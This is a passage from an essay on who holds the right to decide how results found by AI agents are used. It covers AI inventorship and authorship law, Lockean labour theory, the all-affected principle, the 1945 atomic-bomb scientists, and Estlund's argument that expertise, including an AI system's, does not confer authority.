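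This limit makes sense because a patent on the container would stop everyone else in the country from making one, even a person who later thought of it independently, whereas owning a calf does not stop the neighbours from breeding their own. Parliament can reasonably decide who should have the power that a patent gives, without following the rule for calves.

Lord Justice Birss, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, would have let the applications go ahead. He thought Thaler had done what the Act required by honestly stating what he believed the inventor to be and why he claimed the right to the patents. In his view, patent officials did not have to be satisfied that the claim was sound. The Supreme Court agreed that officials need not investigate a plausible claim, but held that they could refuse one that was legally impossible.

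The German patent office rejected Thaler's application because it named DABUS as inventor. On appeal, he put forward four versions. In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice rejected the version that named DABUS as inventor and another that named nobody. It also rejected a version that named Thaler but added to the patent's description that DABUS had created the invention, because this left it unclear who the inventor was. It accepted the fourth, which named Thaler as inventor with the remark that he had "prompted" DABUS to generate the invention. The court treated this remark as legally irrelevant.

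The German judges held in 2024 that a person can be the inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if an AI system did more. The contribution need not be inventive on its own. The judges did not decide what would be enough, but listed possibilities from owning the system to starting the search or choosing among its results. They were confident that someone would always qualify, because no known system searched for inventions without human preparation or influence. AI agents now need less help, but people still choose most of the problems they work on.

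The British judges added that their decision "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. An applicant who thinks the machine did nearly everything therefore has a strong reason to name himself as the inventor. Officials in all three countries generally accept the inventor named on the form, as long as it is a person, so a patent is weak evidence of who or what caused an invention, for much the same reason that an author list is.

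### The American test of conception

In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its 2024 guidance on AI, which applied the test courts use to decide which of several people are joint inventors. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) limits that test to cases with more than one human contributor. An AI system can't be a joint inventor, so a person who works alone with one has to pass only the ordinary test for a sole inventor.

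That test is conception. The inventor must have formed in her mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

The antibiotic team began the search knowing only that it wanted a compound that would kill the bacterium. Once a researcher had read the agent's proposal, she knew the exact structure, but it is hard to say whether she had conceived the compound or merely learned of it.

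The guidance gives her some support. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, accepts that they can "generate ideas", and notes that inventors have always been free to use other people's ideas and help. But the same passage describes AI as a tool of the human who conceived the invention, which assumes that a human did. If a colleague had handed the researcher the finished structure, the colleague would normally be the inventor. The guidance doesn't explain why getting the structure from software should put her in a better position.

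Its short passage on plant patents suggests a stricter answer. A grower who notices that a plant is new and propagates it has not invented it, because an inventor must also have contributed to creating the plant. The antibiotic team did more than this grower, since it chose the bacterium and supplied the data, but nobody on the team designed the molecule. The team's claim would be much stronger if a chemist then altered the compound to make it less toxic, because she would have conceived the altered version herself.

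An examiner may never raise the problem, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. A rival manufacturer that wanted to sell the drug would have more reason to raise it and could ask a court to examine the agent's logs. The court might also be stricter than the USPTO. Rich and Borella (2025) note that both sets of guidance rest on the same earlier cases. They attribute the revision to a change of administration, under which examiners have been told to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

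The same team would probably qualify as inventors more easily in Germany, where choosing the target and testing the compound may count as a significant influence on the outcome. So the researchers' claim to be inventors of the same discovery could be secure in one country and open to challenge in another.

### The case for AI inventors

If no researcher conceived the compound, it has no inventor under American law, and nobody can hold a valid patent on it. Abbott and Thaler argued in the Federal Circuit that this is bad policy, because patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure. Their argument doesn't require DABUS to respond to incentives, since its owner would hold the patent. The argument is serious for an antibiotic, because a manufacturer may not pay for years of trials if competitors can copy the drug as soon as a regulator approves it. A team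 that can't get a patent also has more reason to keep its discovery secret.

The American judges called this argument speculative and said it had no basis in the Act. The British judges accepted that rapid advances in AI may have made such questions more important, but their task was to interpret the British Act as it stood. These answers show that a legislature would have to adopt the policy, not that the policy would be a mistake.

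A better reply is that the incentive doesn't require an AI inventor. A legislature could give the patent to whoever set up the search, or create a shorter-lived right for inventions with no human inventor. Under the German approach, even this is unnecessary in most cases, because there is nearly always a person to name. Naming the system would make the record more honest, as supporters of AI inventorship could still argue, but a separate box on the form for the AI systems involved would do the same without giving anyone new rights.

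### Copyright in what a machine makes

Thaler had also tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the US Copyright Office. He listed a system he called the Creativity Machine as the picture's only author and himself as its owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld the Office's refusal, because the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human being to have authored the work in the first instance.

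Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary of *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court did not consider this argument because he had given it up at the Copyright Office. The court also left open whether the Constitution requires a human author. Judge Patricia Millett wrote that the rule "does not impede the protection of works made with artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* takes this to mean that the ruling will have little practical effect.

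The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. Bomboy (2026) notes in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Court gave no reasons. The lower court's ruling therefore stands, but the justices have not endorsed it.

Under an explicit rule in British copyright law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, still gives this as the UK position in November 2026. If the antibiotic agent wrote a report by itself, the researchers who set up the project would be the most likely authors, though the developer might also claim to have made some of the arrangements. Thaler could have relied on a similar rule for patents, but the 1977 Act has none. Italy, by contrast, amended its copyright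 law in October 2025 to protect only works of human ingenuity, including those made with AI tools if they result from the author's intellectual work.

### Does the rule protect humans or capacities?

Abbott and others object that rules like these are "human exceptionalism", which denies AI systems a status merely because they are not human. Caterina Moruzzi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, replies that "human" in copyright law is shorthand for a set of capacities.

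She names three features of authorship. First, the author's intentions explain why the result is the kind of work it is. Second, the author guides how the work takes shape, without having to control every detail. Third, the work expresses a point of view that others can attribute to the author, who can defend or revise it. Her example is *Red Wall*, for which the artist Andy Goldsworthy spread wet clay on a gallery wall and let it crack as it dried. A dry lakebed may have similar cracks, but only Goldsworthy can explain why his are there and answer for what they do to the building.

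American cases between human beings support her reading. In one, a man was the author of a map because he had directed, in specific detail, the printer who drew it. The printer was human and physically made the map, but this was not enough to make the printer its author. In another, the court held that a promoter who had given an animator a general brief and kept the right to approve the result was not an author of the animation. A scientist who tells an agent to look for something interesting and approves what comes back is in a position close to the promoter's.

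Moruzzi claims only that nobody has shown that current AI systems have these capacities. Her account would not rule out a future system that had all three as an author. It explains the purpose of the human-author rule well, but courts today would probably still reject such a system because it is not human, and recognizing it as an author would require a new law.

She also limits her argument to copyright, because an inventor needs a fuller understanding than an author does. A photographer doesn't need to know how a camera works, but an inventor must have a definite idea of the invention and describe it well enough for a skilled person to make it. A research agent could often write such a description, perhaps better than its users could. An argument against AI inventors would therefore be fairly weak if it rested only on the need to describe the invention. It would also need something like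 Moruzzi's other conditions, or the point that an agent can't answer for what it claims.

Moruzzi argues that owning an AI system does not make someone the author of its output. American law lets employers own what their staff write, but that rule only transfers rights in a work that already has an author. She would leave authorless output in the public domain. Giving the rights to the owners of AI models could let a few companies restrict access to an enormous amount of material, and she sees little reason to think it would lead more people to create things.

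### What a contract can and cannot transfer

An AI developer could still try to get rights in its customers' discoveries through its terms of service, which are a contract with the user. Under British patent law, an agreement made with the inventor before the invention can give someone else the right to the patent. Suppose the company behind the antibiotic agent required its customers to hand over half the rights in anything they discovered. If a researcher on the team was the inventor, and the university had agreed to those terms, the company could have a claim to half the patent.

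If nobody was the inventor, there would be no patent to share. The company might still be able to enforce a promise to pay it part of the sales or to keep the compound secret, because such a promise doesn't depend on there being an inventor. But the promise would bind only those who had agreed to it, so a manufacturer that read about the compound in a journal would owe the company nothing.

A university should therefore read these terms before the search begins and check whether they conflict with its promises to funders or staff. A clause that gives all the output to the customer settles ownership between the customer and the developer, but it can't make the customer an inventor.

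### What a patent owner can decide

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention for a limited time. If the university has one, it can choose which manufacturer gets a licence and at what price, or in many cases refuse to license the compound. In return, it has to publish a description that would let other chemists make the compound, so it can't use a patent to keep the antibiotic secret.

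The right to stop others does not include permission to sell. The university would still need a drug regulator's approval before any manufacturer could supply patients, and the sign of toxicity might lead the regulator to refuse. A patent also would not exempt the laboratory from the rules on storing dangerous chemicals.

Without a patent, the university's control would depend largely on secrecy and mostly end when the paper was published. Any qualified manufacturer could then make the compound, subject to the same safety rules. With a patent, the university could sell its control to a manufacturer, but the researchers would still have to correct their paper if the toxicity figure proved wrong.

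## What gives someone the right to decide how a result is used

Patent law may let a university refuse to license its antibiotic, but this doesn't explain why the university should have that power, and many discoveries are never patented. When no law determines who controls a result, people tend to assume that whoever produced it should decide how it is used. The company whose AI agent found the compound could claim control on that basis, and so could the researchers who set up the search.

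### The central argument

Their claim faces a short argument.

1. Having produced a result shows only that a party has a causal relation to it.
2. A right to decide how others may use the result needs some further ground.
3. The candidate grounds are a mandate from the people the decision affects, accountability for the consequences, lawful ownership, and relevant competence.
4. Production alone supplies none of these.
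5. Therefore, production alone gives nobody a right to decide how others may use the result.

Producing a result does not by itself give a chemist, an AI agent or the agent's developer the right to decide how it is used. But a chemist who found a compound may well have that right if she also owns the patent, or if a health ministry has put her in charge.

The first premise leaves room for valuing the work of producing a result. Unlike a storm that causes a shipwreck, a chemist who spends ten years solving a problem puts effort and skill into it, and these are reasons to give her credit. But as Merton saw, scientists have long accepted that a discoverer can have all the credit for a finding without controlling it.

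The second premise rests on what a right to decide requires of other people. If the university may decide whether the compound goes into trials, everyone else has to accept its decision, including those who would have decided differently. They can reasonably ask why. "Because we made it" explains how the compound came to exist, but gives them no reason to defer. Suppose a technician accidentally knocks one flask into another and creates a new poison. She produced it, but nobody thinks this gives her the right to decide who is exposed to it.

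The third premise is a list, and the political philosopher Laura Valentini gives some reason to think it is incomplete. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), she separates who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide, then looks at why we give particular decisions to particular people. Marc decides which charity gets his money because it is his money. A lecturer sets the exam for her own course because this tends to produce good exams. When a university department hires someone, the whole department might vote, or a small committee might choose with help from outside experts, and the better method depends on the department. Valentini concludes that no general principle determines who should decide, and that the answer depends on what each practice is for.

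If she is right, someone could add to the four grounds. Under French copyright law, for example, only the author may decide whether to make a work public, a right that seems to come directly from having produced it. The usual justification is that a novel or a painting expresses its author's personality, and that people should not have to reveal themselves to strangers against their will. That is a good reason to protect an unpublished diary, but it hardly applies to an antibiotic, whether a chemist or an agent found it, because a molecule expresses nobody's personality.

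### The grounds applied to the antibiotic

The antibiotic team knows that its compound kills the bacterium in a dish and may be toxic to people. Someone has to decide whether to try it on patients.

The team's toxicologist can estimate the dose at which the compound starts to damage the liver. This competence is a good reason for a hospital or a regulator to appoint her to decide how the compound is used, but she has no right to decide until somebody appoints her, just as a brilliant lecturer has no right to set another university's exam unless asked. The same applies to any expert, including an AI system that judges better than people do. Finding the compound doesn't prove competence to decide about its use either, since the agent may have searched only for compounds that kill their target well.

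Accountability is a reason to let the university decide, since it may have to pay compensation if the compound injures someone. It supports giving the university the power to stop the drug's use, because it would be unfair to hold the university responsible for a drug it could not recall. It gives much weaker support to a power to go ahead with the drug, because being ready to pay for an injury does not entitle anyone to cause it.

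The university may also legally own the compound, but it would still need the regulator's approval even with a patent. The agent does not own the compound, and the researchers probably do not either.

The remaining source of the right to decide how a result is used is a mandate from the people affected. The simplest kind is consent. A patient who understands the risk of liver damage and agrees to join a trial has authorised the doctors to expose her to it, but she can't authorise them to expose anyone else. A drug regulator has a broader, less direct mandate from a legislature that many of the future patients elected. Running the search doesn't in itself give the team either kind of mandate.

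Consent also can't cover all of an antibiotic's effects. The more widely doctors use it, the sooner bacteria become resistant to it, and resistant bacteria infect people who never took the drug. Those people, some of whom haven't been born yet, have an interest in how doctors use the antibiotic today.

### Who counts as affected?

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas decides to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the upper atmosphere from an enormous gun. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, use the story to ask who besides the billionaire should have a say. The principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. On this view, people all over the world should have a say about the gun, even if they don't live in Texas.

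The idea goes back at least to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl called the principle probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but went on to list its problems. He mentioned a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

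The political philosopher Robert Goodin sharpened the difficulty in a 2007 article. On the obvious reading, the principle gives a say to the people whom a decision *actually* affects, but who they are often depends on what is decided. Suppose the university can license its antibiotic for use in hospitals or on pig farms, but not both. The decision will change the lives of patients if it chooses hospitals, or of farmers if it chooses farms. On this reading, the university can't know whom to consult until it has decided, which is too late. Yet both groups have something at stake, whichever option wins.

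Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom the decision could *possibly* affect. He restates it in *Democratically Binding* (2011) as covering everyone who will probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That includes almost anybody, because the money and staff that go into one antibiotic could have gone into something else that might have benefited them. Goodin concluded that, ideally, nearly everybody on earth would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it was made. Lagerspetz (2015) quotes the passage in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*.

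He did not think this was practical, but he said that including too many people would do no harm. If people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random, and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz tests this with a thousand people whom a decision affects and a million whom it does not. About half the million should vote each way, leaving the thousand to settle the result.

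Even if Goodin's assumption holds, this is only roughly true. When a million people vote at random, the gap between the two sides is typically around a thousand votes. If all thousand affected people voted the same way, they would still lose about 16% of the time. If they split 600 to 400, the side with 600 would win only about 58% of the time. Lagerspetz's own objection is more serious. People vote on prejudice and on what they think of their neighbours' lives, as well as on their interests. If 501,000 of the million voted against the thousand out of mild dislike, the thousand would lose even if the other 499,000 voted with them.

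Lagerspetz also points out that the principle was supposed to be a way to draw the line between those who get a say and those who don't. If it includes everyone, we have to draw any workable line on some other basis.

Some versions are less demanding. In the book that Fung and Gray edited, Mark Warren counts only effects on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. That would include a patient who may die of the infection but not a rival chemist annoyed about losing the race. The form of influence can also vary. Fung and Gray note that people can have influence by speaking at a hearing or through rules that oblige the decision-maker to review the effects on them. In 2007, Goodin suggested a fallback in which people harmed by decisions they had no part in would be compensated under international law.

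Valentini thinks the principle applies more to how people should decide than to who should decide. A woman who turns down a marriage proposal affects her suitor deeply. He gets no vote on whom she marries, but she should consider his feelings when she tells him. Valentini sees exceptions even to this. A hiring committee, for example, should treat candidates fairly but shouldn't choose the one who most needs the job.

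This seems right about marriages, where one person's freedom is at stake, but it understates the claim of people who face serious physical harm. If a decision may destroy a patient's liver, the university must do more than promise to consider her. She can insist on giving her own consent or, where individual consent is impossible, on having someone answerable to her among those who decide. The all-affected principle may not produce a list of voters, but it does show when a decision has left out people with a strong claim to be heard. The antibiotic team leaves out such people if it decides everything by itself.

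### Locke on labour

According to the argument's fourth premise, a producer has to get ownership from elsewhere, usually from the law. The English philosopher John Locke thought that ownership could come from work. In his *Second Treatise* (1689), he supposes that God gave the earth to everyone in common, and asks how anyone could come to own part of it without everybody else's permission. He answers that each man owns his person and therefore his labour. When he takes something out of its natural state, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his.

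Locke's example is a man who gathers acorns under an oak and eats them. Nobody can deny that the nourishment is his, so the acorns must have become his at some point. Locke argues that if picking them up did not make them his, carrying them home or boiling them could not have either. And if the man had needed everyone's consent first, he would have starved.

A defender of makers could say the same about the antibiotic. Chemists could in principle make a vast number of small molecules, and the one that kills this bacterium lay unused among them, like an acorn on the ground, until somebody picked it out. If picking it out made it the finder's property, then producing the result was enough by itself to establish one of the four grounds.

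The theory gives the agent no claim, because the agent does not own itself. Locke also counted "the Turfs my Servant has cut" as his own property, so the agent's work would belong to someone else, but it isn't clear whether that is the developer who built the agent or the team that hired it. Locke's passage on bread suggests even more claimants. He observes that the labour in a loaf includes that of the people who trained the oxen, mined the iron and felled the timber for the plough. He was explaining why bread is worth more than acorns rather than who owns it. Still, an antibiotic depends on at least as much earlier labour, and if labour gives ownership, we need a way to stop every earlier chemist from claiming a share. Wages and contracts usually do this, so labour alone does not settle who owns the result.

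The idea of mixing one's labour with things is also unclear. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher broadly sympathetic to Locke, asked in 1974 why someone who mixes something he owns with something he doesn't should gain the second rather than lose the first. For example, someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea does not come to own the sea.

Locke held that labour could earn someone property only if "enough, and as good" was left for others. A man who drinks from a river wrongs nobody, because the others still have a whole river. If only one compound kills the bacterium, giving one party exclusive control of it leaves nothing as good for anyone else. Nozick replied that a researcher who invents a drug and will sell it only on his own terms leaves other people no worse off than if he had never invented it. But Nozick recognised that this justifies exclusive rights only for a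 limited time, because somebody else might later have invented the drug independently. If another team with a similar AI agent would have found the antibiotic within months, this argument would justify exclusive rights only for a short time.

Locke's other limit was that nobody could rightfully take more than he could use before it spoiled. A man who let his venison rot had taken his neighbour's share. A drug formula doesn't rot, but its benefits are wasted while the university refuses to let anyone make the drug. In his *First Treatise*, Locke added that a person in extreme need has a right to part of another's surplus. His theory is therefore a poor defence for an owner who wants to keep a life-saving medicine off the market.

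Even if labour did make the finder the owner, owning a thing doesn't give someone control over other people's safety. A woman who owns a car may sell it or lend it, but she may not drive it past a school as fast as she likes. Locke accepted this limit in *The Second Treatise of Government*, where people are free to dispose of their possessions only "within the bounds of the law of nature", which forbids harming others in their life or health.

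Locke's argument somewhat weakens the fourth premise. Pointing out that the law assigns ownership differently doesn't easily refute his argument, because a follower of Locke thinks the law should reward labour. The safest course is to narrow the conclusion to decisions that put other people at risk. Finding the antibiotic may earn someone the right to sell it, but not the right to decide that patients will take it without knowing about the toxicity, or that a neighbourhood will live beside the factory that makes it.

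### Do the makers know the dangers best?

Another argument for letting makers decide is that they know more about the result. The antibiotic team has seen the toxicity test. The developer may know that its agent tends to ignore side effects unless someone asks about them. A regulator knows neither until someone tells it, so it may seem foolish to let the regulator decide.

Knowledge of this kind does create duties. If someone knows of a serious danger that others have not noticed, and can tell them at little cost, she ought to tell them. Makers are in this position more often than other people. They also helped to create the danger, so we can expect them to warn others even when it costs them something. The antibiotic team should report the toxicity result to the regulator, to any manufacturer and to every laboratory that has a sample, even if this delays the paper. (The agent can't have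 such a duty if it is not a moral agent, but its developer can design it to report alarming results.)

A warning is useless if nobody listens, so the duty to warn comes with a right to be heard. Those who decide how a result is used should read the warnings its makers send, and should explain why if they go ahead anyway.

The people who produce a result do not also get a right to decide how it is used, mainly because they can share what they know. Once the team has handed over its data and explained it, the regulator knows about the toxicity too. The team may still be better at interpreting an odd result, which is a reason to keep it available as an adviser.

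Knowing a danger also does not settle what to do about it. Suppose that of every 100 patients who would otherwise die, the drug saves 30 and causes liver failure in 2. The team may know these figures better than anyone, but the figures don't show whether doctors should give the drug to people with milder infections, who would probably recover without it, or keep it in reserve so that resistance develops more slowly. That choice depends on how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. The team has no special insight into this, and its members may have a career or a share price to protect.

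Emergencies are an exception. If a researcher sees that the agent is about to order a large batch of an untested compound, and there's no time to ask anyone, she should stop the order. The emergency gives her the power to pause things until someone with authority can look at them, but not to decide what happens to the compound after that.

### The scientists of 1945

The scientists who built the atomic bomb argued about most of this in the summer of 1945. They worked for the Manhattan Project, a secret American programme begun largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready, but the war with Japan continued.

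That month, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a committee to advise on atomic energy, which the Nuclear Museum describes in *The Interim Committee* (2014). Four physicists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, served as its Scientific Panel. On 1 June the committee also heard from executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and two other companies, according to *The Manhattan Project*. It concluded that day that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

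Three documents from the following weeks show what scientists claimed for themselves.

| Document | What the scientists recommended | What they claimed for scientists | Who they thought should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 11 June | Show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island first | A duty to warn, but no authority on policy | The highest political leaders, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public before any use on Japan |
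| Scientific Panel, 16 June | Tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the work, then use the bomb militarily | No ownership, and no special competence in political, social or military problems | The government |
| Szilard petition, 17 July | Don't use the bomb unless Japan has heard detailed surrender terms and refused them | A voice on the moral questions | The President |

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They did not "presume to speak authoritatively" about national or international policy, but they thought they had to speak because they belonged to a small group who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind had not heard of. They acknowledged that it might seem strange for the scientists who had started the project to be reluctant to see the bomb used. They replied that they had hurried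 to build it because of Germany. Having built it for that reason did not commit them to supporting its use for a different one.

Franck and colleagues knew more about some of their subjects than others. They predicted that other nations might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They were less qualified to predict how world opinion would react to a surprise attack. They offered their ideas about international control only as preliminary suggestions for statesmen and lawyers to study.

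Five days later, the Scientific Panel rejected ownership and competence as grounds for scientists to decide how atomic energy was used. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi wrote that "we, as scientific men, have no proprietary rights" over its use, and said they had no special competence in solving the political, social and military problems it raised.

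Yet the physicists had just written that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", because they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. They could estimate how bright and loud a demonstration would be, but whether it would persuade the Japanese government to surrender was the kind of question on which they claimed no special competence. The committee had asked for their opinion, and they reported openly that their colleagues disagreed. But their opinion probably carried weight because they were famous physicists, and a disclaimer in the last paragraph could not change that. The committee agreed with them on 21 June, according to a government history put online by OSTI, a US government science office.

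Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the Chicago report, then wrote to the President. His first version, dated 3 July, asked the President to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures, but *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* explains that he never submitted it and rewrote it to attract wider support. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked the President to use his power as commander-in-chief to set conditions on using the bomb rather than forbid it.

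In a 1945 letter, Szilard asked Edward Teller, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, to sign the petition, which he said rested on "purely moral considerations". Any citizen may raise such considerations, but in July 1945 hardly any citizens outside the project knew about the bomb. Teller declined, replying that the accident of having worked out the bomb should not give scientists a voice in how it was used. His position goes well beyond the argument that making the bomb gave him no right to decide its use. Under that argument, he was still free to object, as anyone else could have done if they had known.

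#### What deference cost

Franck's group, the Panel and Szilard all left the decision with the government, which had the legal authority to make it. It is much less clear that the government had a mandate from the people affected. Americans had elected Roosevelt and Truman in 1944 without knowing about the bomb. The people of Hiroshima had the most at stake, and the only proposals that gave Japan any chance to respond were the petition's public surrender terms and the ultimatum that Franck's group had suggested. Secrecy had removed most of the ways those affected could influence the decision, and the scientists were among the few people left who could speak for them.

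The scientists did not get a proper hearing. The committee had reached its conclusion ten days before the Franck Report was finished, according to the Nuclear Museum's article on the report (2017). A military censor later inked out one sentence of the report and cut the mention of tacticians from a line saying that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". Szilard's petition did not reach the President or Stimson before the bomb fell on Hiroshima, according to the museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had asked Winston Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, as Greg Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest*. The National Archives hold lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the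 petition, thinks officials probably used these lists to punish the signers.

Under Valentini's distinction, the President may have been the right person to decide, but the process was poor because he did not see a petition in which 70 of the project's own scientists objected. Historians still disagree about whether his decision was right, but even someone who thinks it was can think he should have read the petition first.

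The Scientific Panel bears some of the blame. Its members could have told the committee that they did not know whether a demonstration would work, and that people who understood Japanese politics should judge. They could also have asked the committee to hear from Franck's group directly. They could have been modest about their own authority without endorsing the plan in front of them. After the war had in effect ended, the Panel was more willing to comment on policy, and it gave opinions on the future of national security in its letter to Stimson of 17 August 1945.

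Scientists who have no right to decide can also refuse to go on helping. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. He needed nobody's authority to do that, and he left the decision about the bomb to others. The project continued without him, and very few of his colleagues quit.

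## Whether a more reliable system should decide

In 1945 the Scientific Panel said that its members had no special competence in political and military problems, which was one reason to leave the decision about the bomb to the government. That reason would not apply to an AI system that predicted the consequences of a decision better than any government could. Suppose a successor to the antibiotic agent forecasts more reliably than the regulator's experts which compounds will harm patients, how quickly bacteria will become resistant and how many people will die under each policy. It may then seem perverse to let the experts decide.

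### The case for letting the system decide

Human mistakes already kill many people. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. It also notes that language models often diagnose as well as doctors, and sometimes better. Excessive caution kills people too. If a committee misreads the evidence and delays a safe antibiotic for a year, some patients die who would otherwise have lived, although nobody can say which ones.

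The natural compromise, in which the system advises and people decide, can waste much of the system's accuracy. Suppose the system judges whether each of 1,000 compounds is safe and is right about 90% of them, while a committee is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 260 compounds, of which the system is right about 180 and the committee about 80. If the committee always follows its own view, it makes 200 errors instead of the system's 100. To do better than the system, the committee would have to overrule it mainly in those 80 cases, without knowing in advance which they are.

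Philosophers call a general version of this the track-record argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgement with its verdict risks making you less accurate. Some evidence suggests that people waste good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. King draws a similar lesson from chess, where people and programs have played in teams. Human contributions that helped when programs were weak may become useless or harmful as the programs get stronger.

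The argument also applies to knowledge. King thinks that requiring human approval for every machine action may slow science without making it more reliable. A laboratory that waits for approvals will run fewer experiments.

### Estlund's question

The best-known reply to arguments of this kind comes from the philosopher David Estlund in *Democratic Authority* (2007). Estlund accepts that political decisions can be good or bad and that some people judge this better than others. He denies that this gives them authority, by which he means the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

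We let doctors make decisions because they know more than we do, but Estlund thinks that their right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. A surgeon may not force an operation on a stranger, even if she correctly judges that he needs it.

We need another premise to get from expertise to authority. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tests the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, Catholics would have a right to rule if we decided they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would need to decide that. Estlund thinks the argument is no better for economists. It is no better for an AI system either, because a developer convinced by its own tests could put its system in charge of everyone else.

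Estlund thinks a justification for authority must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Reasonable views include many mistaken ones, but not crazy or vicious ones. Accuracy still matters on this account. If an equal chance of influencing the result were enough, we could settle elections by tossing a coin, since everyone's chance would be zero. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A wrong verdict still binds the jailer, who may not simply release a convicted prisoner he knows is innocent. It binds him partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

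In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan writes that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. He adds in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, often without knowing what they are doing. If a panel of economists blocks a tariff, for example, it may be protecting consumers from the majority. This is a fair objection to unlimited majority rule, but it doesn't give the economists authority. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he had never denied there could be legitimate bosses, and that he wanted to know what made them legitimate.

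Viehoff (2016) reports in *Authority and Expertise* that other philosophers doubt anyone can draw a principled line between reasonable and unreasonable views, so he rejects rule by experts on different grounds. He begins with the best argument he can find for obeying experts. In his example, you have a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who cannot reach you tells another passenger how to revive you. The passenger has a duty to try to save you, and the best way to do that is to follow the doctor's orders, so he ought to obey.

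This argument works only if the passenger can identify the doctor more reliably than he can work out the treatment himself. People can often do this in medicine, because even those who disagree about how medicine works can see whose patients recover. But I can check someone's record on moral questions only against my own considered moral views. So people with different views will pick different moral experts, and no single expert will have authority over most of them.

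Viehoff is writing about governments, but his argument helps divide the antibiotic question into two parts. A regulator can compare the system's forecasts of liver damage with what later happened to patients, but it can't check in the same way whether the system is right that a certain amount of liver damage is worth accepting.

### Believing a system without obeying it

How much to believe a system is a question of epistemic weight, the influence a source should have on what we think is true. King holds that the most weight should go to whichever person, AI system or combination of the two has proved most reliable at the task. On this view, a scientist should not overrule a machine's well-tested conclusion because it feels wrong, and a system should not get extra weight for doing well on unrelated tests. When nobody knows which source is more reliable, King wants an experiment that can distinguish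 between their answers.

He discusses this under the heading of "scientific authority". He also argues that choosing science's objectives is a political and ethical decision, which AI systems should inform but not make. The heading could suggest that the most reliable system should also decide what happens to a result, but on his account the regulator could believe everything the system predicts about the antibiotic and still be the one to decide whether patients get it.

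Nor does the regulator have to believe everything. Lange rejects the view that a reliable system's output should simply replace the user's own reasons. He thinks people should defer to such a system by default, but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
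- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

If a toxicologist knows that a freezer failed and spoiled half the samples, she has good reason to doubt the system's figure, however good its record. Such exceptions also partly answer the track-record argument, because they help the committee find some of the 80 cases in which it is right and the system is wrong. But a committee that treats every hunch as new evidence will introduce more errors than it corrects.

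### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the toxicologist finds nothing wrong, and everyone accepts the system's estimate of an 80% chance that the antibiotic is safe enough to use. They still have to decide whether 80% is enough.

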